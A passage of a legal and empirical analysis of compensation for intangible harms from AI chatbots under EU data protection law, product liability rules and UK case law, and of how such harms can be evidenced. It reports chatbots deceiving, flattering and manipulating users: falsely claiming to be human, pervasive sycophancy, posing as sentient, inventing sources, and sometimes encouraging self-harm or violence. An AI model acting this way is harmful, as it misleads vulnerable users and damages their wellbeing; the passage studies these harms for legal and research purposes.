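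Ramakrishnan would limit claims by the kind of conduct instead. He rejects a general duty to avoid causing users severe distress, because it could make a company liable for retiring a model. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in 2025, some users compared their grief to losing a friend. His narrower duty would make a company liable for carelessly releasing a model that sexually exploits children, but not for retiring one. The number of claims could still be enormous, since one badly trained model can behave the same way toward a million children.

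## Non-material damage in European law

European data protection law sets no minimum level of distress for compensation, so someone whose personal data a company has mishandled can claim money for ordinary fear or annoyance. Most American torts would not compensate either. But the claimant first has to show that the company broke a data protection rule, and a company whose chatbot misleads users for months may not have broken one.

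### Three conditions for compensation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 82 gives a right to compensation to anyone who has suffered "material or non-material damage" because an organization infringed the regulation. Non-material damage is loss that is neither physical nor financial. National courts hear these claims and can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the regulation means.

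The CJEU's *UI v Österreichische Post AG* (2023) concerned a company that used an algorithm to infer which political parties Austrians favored from social and demographic criteria, then sold the results for targeted advertising. It inferred that one man had a strong affinity with a certain party. The company did not tell anyone else, but the inference offended him, and he had not consented to the use of his data. He claimed €1,000 for great upset, loss of confidence and a feeling of exposure. The Austrian courts ordered the company to stop using his data but refused him compensation, because Austrian law required such feelings to reach a threshold of seriousness.

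The CJEU held that a claimant must establish three things:

1. the defendant infringed the GDPR;
2. the claimant suffered damage; and
3. the infringement caused the damage.

An infringement is therefore not damage in itself. The CJEU reasoned that Article 82 would not mention damage separately if every infringement counted as damage. It also contrasted compensation with fines, which authorities can impose without proof that anyone suffered damage. But it ruled that national courts cannot require the damage to be serious. The regulation's preamble calls for a broad reading of "damage", and the CJEU thought that a threshold of seriousness would vary from one judge to the next.

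### Proof instead of a threshold

Later in 2023, the CJEU applied the same approach in *Gemeinde Ummendorf*, a case about a German municipality that had briefly published personal data online. According to the Spanish legal publisher Civil Mercantil, the court accepted that even a short loss of control over data can cause non-material damage, and it set no minimum amount of damage. The people affected still had to show that they had suffered such damage.

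The CJEU considered whether negative feelings can be non-material damage in *IP v Quirin Privatbank AG* (2025). A man had applied for a job at a German bank through a professional networking site. A bank employee meant to tell him that the bank could not meet his salary expectations, but she sent the message to a former colleague of his, who forwarded it to him. The applicant said he felt humiliated and feared that the former colleague would pass the information on to employers or use it to compete with him for jobs. A German appeals court decided that humiliation was not damage. The CJEU rejected such a general exclusion. It held that fear and annoyance can be non-material damage, even though they may be part of everyday life, if the claimant proves that he has these feelings, "with their negative consequences", because of the infringement.

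In the CJEU's *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026), an Austrian man signed up for a German optician's newsletter and 13 days later asked the company for a copy of the data it held on him. When it refused, he claimed at least €1,000. The optician said he did this to companies systematically. The CJEU held that damage can include loss of control over one's data, or uncertainty about whether a company has processed it. But a claimant gets no compensation if his own conduct was the determining cause of the damage, as when he hands over his data to create a claim. Melody Stoops, who bought 35 cell phones to sue telemarketers, would probably have lost under this rule too.

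*Brillen Rottler* also limits claims based on fear. A claimant who says she is afraid that someone will misuse her data must persuade the national court that her fear is well founded in the circumstances.

Suppose a companion app exposes its users' conversations. One user was embarrassed for a weekend and has the messages he sent friends about it. Another says she was devastated but offers no other evidence. Under a severity threshold, his claim fails as too minor. Under the CJEU's rule, he can recover a small sum, but she recovers nothing unless the court believes her.

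The severity of the damage still affects the amount of compensation. In *Quirin Privatbank*, the CJEU repeated that a national court can award a minimal sum for minor damage, or even accept an apology where national law allows this, as long as the remedy compensates for the damage in full. The seriousness of the company's fault does not affect the amount, because Article 82 exists only to compensate. A company that exposed conversations deliberately would owe each user no more than one that did so by mistake, for the same damage. Citron and Solove likewise recommend leaving deterrence to other remedies, which here are mainly fines.

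The CJEU's objection to a threshold also applies to its own rule. Judges can disagree about whether a fear is well founded, as they can about whether distress is serious, and a judge who dislikes small claims can reject them for lack of proof. The rule is also hard to apply to annoyance, because a person can be sincerely annoyed just because a company broke the law, and the rule treats the infringement and the damage as distinct. The requirement of "negative consequences" presumably excludes that kind of annoyance, but the CJEU has not explained how much must follow from a feeling before it counts as damage.

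### Whether loss of control is the damage or its cause

When thieves copy a customer list, the people on it lose control of their data at once, whether or not they feel anything. They can claim compensation for that loss alone if it counts as damage. If it is only a possible cause of damage, they must also show a further effect, such as fear.

The CJEU's wording supports both readings. *GDPR damages for loss of control in the EU* (Allnutt and Becker, 2026) describes how Germany's Federal Court of Justice dealt with this in November 2025. A contractor for a music streaming service had failed to delete customers' data, and somebody later offered part of it for sale on the dark web. The German court acknowledged that some CJEU judgments speak of loss of control "causing" damage, and that translations differ. But it asked what that damage could be, since the CJEU does not require any additional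 tangible consequences. The damage would have to lie somewhere between losing control and suffering a consequence, and nobody has said what it is. The court therefore kept to its view that loss of control can itself be damage. It did not have to decide the point, because the customer who sued was also worried and criminals had misused the data.

In a case against Meta, a court in Erfurt asked the CJEU directly whether a brief loss of control is enough, but Allnutt and Becker report that the question was officially withdrawn in February 2026. They read *Brillen Rottler* as support for the German view. That seems right, although the judgment requires that the claimant "actually suffered such damage", so a court could still ask for evidence of something more.

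### What courts have awarded

In the best-known award, the EU's General Court ordered the European Commission in January 2025 to pay €400 to Thomas Bindl, a German. He had used his Facebook account to log in to a Commission website, which sent his IP address to Meta in the United States without the safeguards the law required. The court awarded damages because the transfer had left him uncertain about what was happening to his data. Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg* calls this the first time an EU court recognized that people can receive non-material damages for an unlawful transfer of data. The court applied a separate regulation for EU institutions, not the GDPR, but the two have similar rules on compensation.

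Bindl had also asked for €800 because the Commission had not properly answered his questions about his data, according to Arthur Cox's *All the small things*. The General Court found that the Commission had answered late but that the delay had caused him no damage. The notice of his appeal, the CJEU's *Appeal brought by Mr Thomas Bindl* (2025), shows that he wants the €800 on top of the €400 he was awarded, so he is not challenging that award. The CJEU does not appear to have ruled yet.

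Awards can be much larger when an infringement damages someone's reputation. In October 2025, the General Court ordered the Commission to pay €50,000 to a Greek researcher over a press release by the EU's anti-fraud office (Agence Europe, *EU General Court orders European Commission to pay Greek scientist €50,000*, 2025). By contrast, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested in 2024 that about €100 could be enough for a Facebook user whose only harm was losing control of data that strangers had collected from the site.

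Small awards become expensive when many people can claim them. In August 2026, after a cyberattack on Latvia's road traffic agency, the CJEU judge Ineta Ziemele said on television that all 1.2 million people whose data was stolen had a right to compensation for moral harm. Daily Baltic's *EU judge says CSDD data breach victims deserve compensation* (2026) reports that she thought they could claim before anyone misused the data, but that the state would not have enough resources. Compensation would total €120 million at €100 each, or €480 million at the €400 awarded in Bindl. Her remarks were not a ruling, and a court applying the case law would still have to decide whether each claimant had shown damage. That would take longer if every claimant had to prove that they were afraid than if loss of control were enough.

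### Which chatbot harms involve a data rule

| What happens | Rule the company may have broken | Damage the claimant could try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| A companion app exposes users' conversations | Keep personal data secure | Loss of control, embarrassment, well-founded fear of misuse |
| A company trains a model on users' confidences without a legal basis | Process data lawfully | Loss of control, distress |
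| A company refuses to give a user her chat records | Give people access to their data | Uncertainty about what it holds |
| A chatbot falsely says that a named person committed a crime | Keep personal data accurate | Distress, damage to reputation |
| An assistant infers a voter's politics and uses them to pressure him | Protect data about political opinions | Distress or loss of control, if he objects |
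| A chatbot claims to be human | None that clearly covers the claim | None under Article 82 without an infringement |
| An assistant invents an article and its author | None, because the data concerns no real person | None under Article 82 |

The woman in the companion case could try to bring a data protection claim over the lie. The GDPR requires companies to process data "fairly and in a transparent manner", and she disclosed intimate facts because the company's product misled her about who was receiving them. The company would answer that its privacy notice explained what it did with her data, and that the lie was about the chatbot rather than the data processing. Her argument is reasonable because people decide what to confide partly based on who is listening, but no settled case law supports it.

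Even if she won that argument, she would have to show that her distress came from the infringement. As with Calo's subjective harm, she could recover for her dismay that a company holds what she confided, but probably not for her grief that her friend never existed.

The voter's case resembles *Österreichische Post* if the assistant inferred his politics from their conversations and used that inference to choose its appeals to guilt. If it put the same pressure on everyone, he has no claim under Article 82. Even in the first case, he would have to rely on loss of control alone, because he is content.

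Nearly all the ten million users have no claim under the GDPR over the invented sources, because the false statements are not about them. The one exception is a real scientist to whom the assistant attributes a nonexistent article, because that is inaccurate information about her. Even if she has never used the assistant, she could ask the company to correct the information, and could claim compensation if, for example, colleagues thought she had written something foolish.

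The AI Act does not fill these gaps. A company that lets its chatbot pose as human breaks the Act's disclosure rule, and one that manipulates people harmfully may break its ban on harmful manipulation. The Act provides for fines in these cases but does not give victims a right to compensation.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 product liability rules. Member states must write it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that companies place on the market after that date. The old rules still govern earlier products, which could include a companion app already in use, unless a later change is substantial enough to make the product legally new.

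The directive removes several obstacles that American plaintiffs have faced. Software is a product even when people use it over the internet, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The directive covers free products if the company supplies them commercially, so it covers the companion app. The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a court must consider the needs of its intended users. A companion for lonely people could therefore have to meet a higher standard than a chatbot for writing code. A warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe, and a company cannot exclude its liability in its terms of service.

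Damage is where the directive is narrow. It compensates only for:

- death or personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health";
- damage to property, with some exceptions; and
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for professional purposes.

The preamble describes psychological damage as medically certified harm that affects the victim's general state of health and may require treatment. The woman in the companion case is upset but not ill, so she has no claim. If she developed depression and a doctor certified it, she could recover the cost of therapy and her lost earnings, plus money for her suffering if national law allows it. If two people had equally bad months after learning the truth, the one who saw a doctor might receive thousands of euros and the other nothing.

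There are good reasons for such a rule. Manufacturers are liable without fault, so if ordinary distress counted, even a careful company could owe money to every user it disappointed. A diagnosis also gives the court something to check. But the rule works badly for people who avoid doctors or cannot get an appointment. People drawn to companion apps by loneliness may also have nobody to urge them to seek help.

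The directive also excludes purely financial loss. The consultant who lost a client over an invented source therefore has no claim under it, although her loss would have been enough for standing in an American court. Privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves count as damage either. A voter who is content and a reader with a false belief have suffered none of the kinds of damage the directive lists.

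The directive may also exclude what a chatbot writes. Its preamble states that information, such as the content of media files and e-books, is not a product. In 2021, the CJEU held that a health tip printed in the Austrian newspaper *Krone* was not a defective product, although it told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A company might argue that its chatbot's answers are also information. The user would reply that a newspaper does not generate its advice by running software, and that the directive covers damage that software causes "through its execution". As under the ruling in *Garcia*, a complaint about the app's design is stronger than one about a single answer.

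Someone whose illness does qualify gets help with proof. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company doesn't. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect, or its link to her illness, is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions.

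### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission had planned similar help for people whose harm falls outside product liability. Its proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have covered claims under national law for damage caused by someone's fault in developing or using an AI system. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved a company's fault, courts could sometimes have presumed that the fault led to the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

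People in this position now depend on the ordinary law of 27 member states, with no common rule to help them show how a company's carelessness affected its model's output. The lack of such a rule matters most to people whose harm national law already recognizes, such as victims of unlawful discrimination by an AI system.

The proposal would have done little for the companion user, because it left national law to decide which kinds of damage count. For example, the German Civil Code, as the CJEU quotes it in *Quirin Privatbank*, makes anyone who breaks a law intended to protect others pay for the resulting damage. The woman could argue that the AI Act's disclosure rule is such a law. But the Code allows money for non-material damage only where a statute provides for it, and the cases it lists are injuries to body, health, freedom and sexual self-determination. German courts also award money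 for violations of a person's general right of personality, but only for serious ones, so she would face a seriousness threshold of the kind the GDPR does not allow.

### The United Kingdom

British courts have been less willing to compensate for loss of control. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), Richard Lloyd sued on behalf of about four million iPhone users, alleging that Google had secretly tracked their browsing in 2011 and 2012. He suggested damages of £750 each, or £3 billion in total. To claim for everyone at once, he needed damages that did not depend on how each person had been affected, so he argued that they should all be compensated for losing control of their data. The UK Supreme Court rejected this argument and held that, under the Data Protection Act 1998, a claimant had to prove financial loss or distress distinct from the breach itself.

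The media law blog Inforrm (2023) found the CJEU's reasoning in *Österreichische Post* "markedly similar" to that in *Lloyd* and thought British courts would very probably apply the same approach to the newer UK version of the GDPR. Both courts hold that infringement alone is not damage. But the CJEU has since accepted loss of control as a form of damage, which *Lloyd* did not, and its decisions since Brexit do not bind British courts.

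The Court of Appeal moved closer to the European position in *Farley v Paymaster* (2025). A pension administrator had mailed statements about more than 400 current and former police officers to out-of-date addresses. A lower court struck out most of their claims because they could not show that anyone had opened the envelopes. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision, holding that the officers did not need to prove that a stranger had read their statements and that data protection claims have no threshold of seriousness. The officers could recover for fear that someone would misuse their data, but only if the fear was well founded, which the lower court would have to examine. In *TransUnion*, by contrast, the people whose false alerts had stayed in the company's files lacked standing.

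*Lloyd* still stands after *Farley*, and under the two decisions each British claimant must prove their own harm. If a companion app exposed its users' conversations in Britain, a user who was frightened for good reason could claim even if her fear was mild. A user who was not troubled by the exposure probably could not, although in Germany he might receive about €100. Lawyers would also find it hard to sue for all the users together, because they would need evidence of each user's fear.

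## Proving that an intangible harm occurred

Someone who claims an intangible harm usually has to show what happened to a particular person. The evidence can come from the user's own account, a clinician's assessment, conversation logs, controlled experiments or the company's usage data, but each of these is incomplete. A log can prove that a chatbot claimed to be human, but not how the woman in the companion case felt when she learned the truth. An experiment showing that chatbots make people lonelier on average wouldn't prove that one made her lonely.

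### The user's own account

The woman knows better than anyone how upset she is, and if her distress is mild, her own account may be the only evidence of it. Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *From Lived Experience to Insight*, collected accounts like hers from 283 people. They sorted the 290 usable incidents into 19 kinds of AI behavior (such as flattery, insensitivity and refusing to help), 21 psychological impacts and 15 contexts that affected how people reacted. The impact interfered with daily activities in 51 percent of incidents. It lasted a few days in 34 percent and a few weeks in 28 percent.

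These figures don't measure how common such harm is, because the researchers accepted only people who had already had a bad psychological experience with a chatbot and had personal experience of mental health problems. The 51 percent is a share of bad experiences rather than of users. The survey also found that the same behavior could affect people differently. A harmful suggestion might lead one user to distrust the chatbot and another, with an eating disorder, to hurt herself. A reviewer who knows only what the chatbot wrote cannot tell which happened.

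People also miss signs of harm in themselves. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 185 reports of harm gathered by a support group, the Human Line Project. Users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote 90. The second group mentioned social isolation more often by 54 percentage points and loss of insight by 38. Someone with a delusion (a fixed false belief) may not recognize it as one. But relatives may also be more likely to report the most severe cases, and nobody verified either set of reports.

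### Clinical assessment

A clinician can compare a patient's account with the patient's symptoms and medical history, and look for other causes. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026), Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched the records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center for psychosis linked to chatbot use. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), they found 28 cases among 215,712 mental health patients. The chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 64 percent of the cases and had rarely set off new ones.

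The search also found 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no record of using a chatbot. A patient's belief that an AI is speaking to him is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot made him ill.

Medical records are also incomplete, because they cover only people who sought treatment and contain only what those patients disclosed. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, notes that some patients mention using a chatbot but not what they told it. It adds that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis and that the case reports of it cannot establish causation. In one such report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause.

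A diagnosis would make the companion user's case much stronger under the EU's new product liability rules, but she is not ill. A clinician could confirm that she is distressed, but would rely mostly on what she says.

### Conversation logs

Logs are the best evidence of what a chatbot wrote. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm or whose families reported it. The logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some of the logs came through the Human Line Project, so some of the same people may also appear in the study by Morrin and colleagues.

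The researchers developed an inventory of 28 codes, which are labels for what a message contains. The codes cover sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user), romantic or friendly attachment, delusional content, talk of harming oneself or others, and the user's mental health. A language model applied the codes to every message, and the researchers checked a sample of its work. Their main findings were:

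- More than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic.
- In 21 percent of their messages, the chatbots presented themselves as sentient.
- Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 percent of their messages.
- Users expressed suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56 percent of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in about 10 percent.
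- Users expressed violent thoughts about others in 82 messages. The paper gives both 17 and 33 percent as the share of cases in which the chatbot encouraged them.

The rest of the conversation was, on average, more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Romance may keep people talking, or people who talk for hours may be more likely to become romantic.

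The study describes severe cases and cannot show how chatbots usually behave. It had no comparison group of unharmed users, and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion. Two of the 19 users supplied 48 percent of the messages, so percentages calculated across all messages depend heavily on those two. The researchers also had no official diagnoses.

Even a genuine log can be incomplete. A user can edit a message or ask for a new answer, so ChatGPT exports a conversation as a branching tree, and the researchers had to choose one branch. They also left out hidden messages, such as system instructions, that can influence a reply. In a lawsuit, the woman's lawyers should ask the company for the whole tree and the hidden messages, since these could show whether the company instructed the chatbot to claim to be human.

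Logs can also help show what sustained a false belief. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) modeled how users and chatbots influence each other and found that the strongest influence sustaining delusional content was the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages. A companion chatbot that has claimed to be human could keep repeating the lie in the same way, without encouragement from the user.

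### Controlled experiments

Experiments can show causation because researchers assign treatments at random. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature, found little evidence that chatbots' design features cause emotional harm across the population. It still recommended legislation, because some users had suffered extreme harm and companies had not shown enough commitment to safety. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) also notes that little research estimates the causal effect of chatbot use on mental health, and that one well-known trial had no group that abstained from using chatbots.

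Recent trials have begun to fill this gap. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 Americans. People who discussed personal problems with a sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used a neutral one. The sycophantic chatbot's users did not spend less time with other people.

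In a newer trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most of them used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations. The researchers found no significant effect on emotional state or wider well-being, but they had designed the trial to detect effects of at least 0.3, so it could have missed smaller ones. Uneven dropout adds some uncertainty, since 14 percent of the two-week group and 26 percent of the one-day group did not complete the final survey of the two-week period.

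Not every trial has found an effect. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes one in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships.

These trials use different baselines, as the parties in the companion case would. The comparison with a neutral chatbot tests the effect of a design feature, while the comparison with no AI tests the overall effect of using a chatbot. Together, the trials provide causal evidence of small average effects on loneliness and social satisfaction, so the Virginia finding now needs some qualification, though it still holds for serious harm.

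Serious harm is hard to study in trials, partly because it is rare. Suppose chatbot use raises the yearly rate of an illness from 2 to 3 per 1,000. A trial would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

### Company usage data

Ten complaints that a chatbot claimed to be human suggest a serious problem if the app has had a thousand conversations, but not if it has had a billion, and only the company knows the total. The company can also compare conversations before and after an update, or run a far larger experiment than any university could by randomly assigning users to two versions of a model.

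The figures that companies publish on how often people use chatbots for personal matters are hard to compare. Anthropic estimated that 2.9 percent of conversations with its chatbot Claude involved emotional support, advice or companionship, as Moore and colleagues report. A study of over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, which Zhao and colleagues cite, put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9 percent of messages. The two figures use different units, conversations and messages, and define the topic differently.

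Usage data also contain little information about users' lives outside the app. A user who stops logging in may have recovered, switched to a competitor or become too ill to use the app. Companies choose what to publish, and JCOTS found a lack of independent testing and incident reporting. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymized data on harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers.

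### From extra cases to one person's case

Even if researchers knew exactly how much chatbots raise the rate of an illness, they might not be able to tell who became ill because of a chatbot. In the example above, a million users would have 3,000 cases a year instead of 2,000. The chatbot causes 1,000 of the 3,000 cases, but if nothing distinguishes them from the rest, the chance that it caused any particular case is one third.

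More generally, if *R* is the rate of the harm among users divided by the rate among comparable people who don't use chatbots, the chance that chatbot use caused a given user's harm is (*R* − 1)/*R*. This exceeds one half, the usual threshold in US civil suits, only if *R* is above 2. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a suit over a morning-sickness drug, a federal appeals court therefore held that the plaintiffs' statistics had to show that the drug more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

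This rule can produce extreme results. At a rate of 3 per 1,000, all 3,000 plaintiffs would lose if they had only statistics, and the company would pay nothing for the 1,000 illnesses it caused. At a rate of 5 per 1,000, the chance that the chatbot caused a given plaintiff's illness would be 60 percent. All 5,000 plaintiffs could win, and the company would also pay for 2,000 illnesses that would have happened anyway. Paying each plaintiff in proportion to the probability would make the total correct in both cases, but at the lower rate most of the money would go to people the chatbot had not harmed.

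Evidence about the individual plaintiff can change the odds. At a rate of 3 per 1,000, the odds that the chatbot caused her harm start at 1 to 2. Suppose her log shows the chatbot building up the delusion for which she was later hospitalized, and such logs are four times as common in cases that a chatbot caused as in other cases. The odds then become 4 to 2, a probability of two thirds. Nobody has yet measured how much more common such logs are, so an expert witness would have to estimate the ratio.

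The calculation also assumes that chatbots never prevent the illness. If they prevented 500 cases a year, they would have to cause 1,500 to bring the total to 3,000, and the chance that a chatbot caused any given case would rise to one half. The calculation treats illness as either present or absent, but in most of the Vanderbilt cases the chatbot worsened symptoms that the patient already had. A court would then have to decide how much worse the chatbot made those symptoms.

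A reporting scheme should record all 3,000 reports as possible cases and look for the cause by comparing users with similar people who don't use chatbots. If it required each report to pass the one-half test, it would reject them all and never discover the 1,000 extra cases.

The companion user does not need these statistics to link her distress to the lie, because she is upset about the lie itself. The voter's link to the model is harder to prove. In Google DeepMind's finance experiment, 62 percent of people who started on the opposite side changed their minds after talking to the model without explicit steering, compared with 35 percent after reading cards. Assuming the model would also have persuaded everyone the cards would have persuaded, there is about a 44 percent chance that a person who changed his mind after talking to the model would not have done so after reading the cards.

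### Finding rare conversations

A company or regulator that wants to find harmful conversations has too many to read, so it needs a classifier, a program that flags the suspicious ones. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches 90 percent of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. Out of a million conversations:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
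|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags, or about 8 percent, are correct. False alarms outnumber real cases because harmless conversations are so much more common than harmful ones. For half the flags to be correct, the classifier would have to flag fewer than one in 1,000 harmless conversations.

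Counting flags would make harmful conversations look 11 times as common as they are. An analyst can correct for this using the classifier's error rates, but a small mistake in those rates can greatly change the estimate. If she thinks the classifier wrongly flags 0.9 percent of harmless conversations when the true figure is 1 percent, she will estimate 2.1 harmful conversations per 1,000, more than double the real number.

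The chat-log study had a similar problem, although its users were much more likely than most to have harmful conversations. In a random sample of messages, the language model applied a code 49 times, and most of the human raters agreed with it in only 19 of those cases. Two researchers also reviewed all 133 messages that the model had marked as expressing violent thoughts and confirmed 82. Moore and colleagues recommend using their tool only to produce broad statistics or to select messages for people to read.

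Human review helps, but reviewing 10,890 flagged conversations at five minutes each would take about 900 hours. Reviewers would also read many private conversations in which nothing was wrong. A flag is therefore a good reason to look at a conversation, but it is not enough to record a harm or accuse a company of causing one.

### Severity and agreement between raters

A severity scale, such as MIT's, sorts harms into ordered levels. It works best when each level depends on checkable facts, such as how long the distress lasted and whether it stopped the person from working. Someone still has to decide whether three months of sadness is worse than a week of being unable to work. The levels also only rank harms, so two mild harms do not add up to a moderate one.

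If two people rate the same report and often disagree, the rating depends on who happened to read it. The simplest measure is the percentage of reports on which they agree, but this can look high by chance when a harm is rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*A* − *C*)/(1 − *C*)

Here *A* is the share of reports on which the raters agreed, and *C* is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For severity levels, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which treats a one-level disagreement as less serious than a three-level one.

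Morrin and colleagues had pairs of clinicians rate each of their 185 reports independently before a third settled disagreements. These are some of the results:

| What the clinicians judged | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide | 100% | 1.00 |
| Admission to hospital | 89.2% | 0.74 |
| Delusions | 70.8% | 0.52 |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 83.8% | 0.44 |
| First episode of a new mental illness | 74.1% | 0.35 |
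| Harm to others | 93.5% | 0.27 |

The clinicians agreed more on deaths and hospital admissions than on delusions, which they had to infer from short written accounts and disagreed about in three reports out of ten. Harm to others had the second-highest percentage agreement but the lowest kappa, because so few reports mentioned it that the clinicians would have agreed about 91 percent of the time by chance.

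Judgments about a chatbot's words can also be reliable if the question is specific. In the chat-log study, agreement between human raters had a kappa of 0.79 for whether the chatbot presented itself as sentient, but only 0.17 for whether it attached grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. Each figure is rough because it comes from 20 messages, but they suggest that reviewers would agree more often about the companion chatbot's claim to be human than about whether a message was too flattering.

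### Where to set the threshold

A reporting scheme or a law can base its threshold on how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, what the system did, or how reports change over time.

A severity threshold suits claims for compensation, because the amount depends on how badly the person was hurt. If the threshold required an illness, it would exclude the companion user. It also depends on mental health judgments that clinicians often disagree about.

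A threshold based on the number of people affected suits the invented sources, which do each user very little harm. But applying it requires the company's data, and a count of unchecked flags could exaggerate the number many times over. It would also exclude a single suicide if it were the only threshold, so a scheme should accept reports that meet either this threshold or one for severity.

A conduct threshold requires the least evidence, because the log is enough to show that the chatbot claimed to be human, set a false deadline or cited a nonexistent article. Nobody has to prove what effect this had. All three recurring cases would qualify, which makes conduct the best basis for accepting a first report. Fines could also depend on conduct alone.

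A rule has to define the prohibited conduct narrowly. A rule against sycophancy would have covered more than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages in Moore and colleagues' chat-log study, and they warn that many of the behaviors they coded also occur in harmless conversations. A rule against claiming to be human when a user sincerely asks would cover far fewer messages.

A threshold based on patterns over time can detect a problem that no single report reveals. Of the 28 Vanderbilt cases, 24 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. In the reports that Morrin and colleagues studied, harm most often began in mid-2025, shortly after OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made the model too sycophantic. But more people were using chatbots by then, and news coverage may have prompted more of them to report problems.

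Comparing companies can help separate these explanations. Suppose complaints that one company's chatbot claimed to be human rise from 20 to 60 a month after an update, while similar complaints about its competitors' chatbots stay the same. General news coverage would probably have increased complaints about all of them, so the update is the more likely cause. The regulator would then have good reason to ask the company for its logs.
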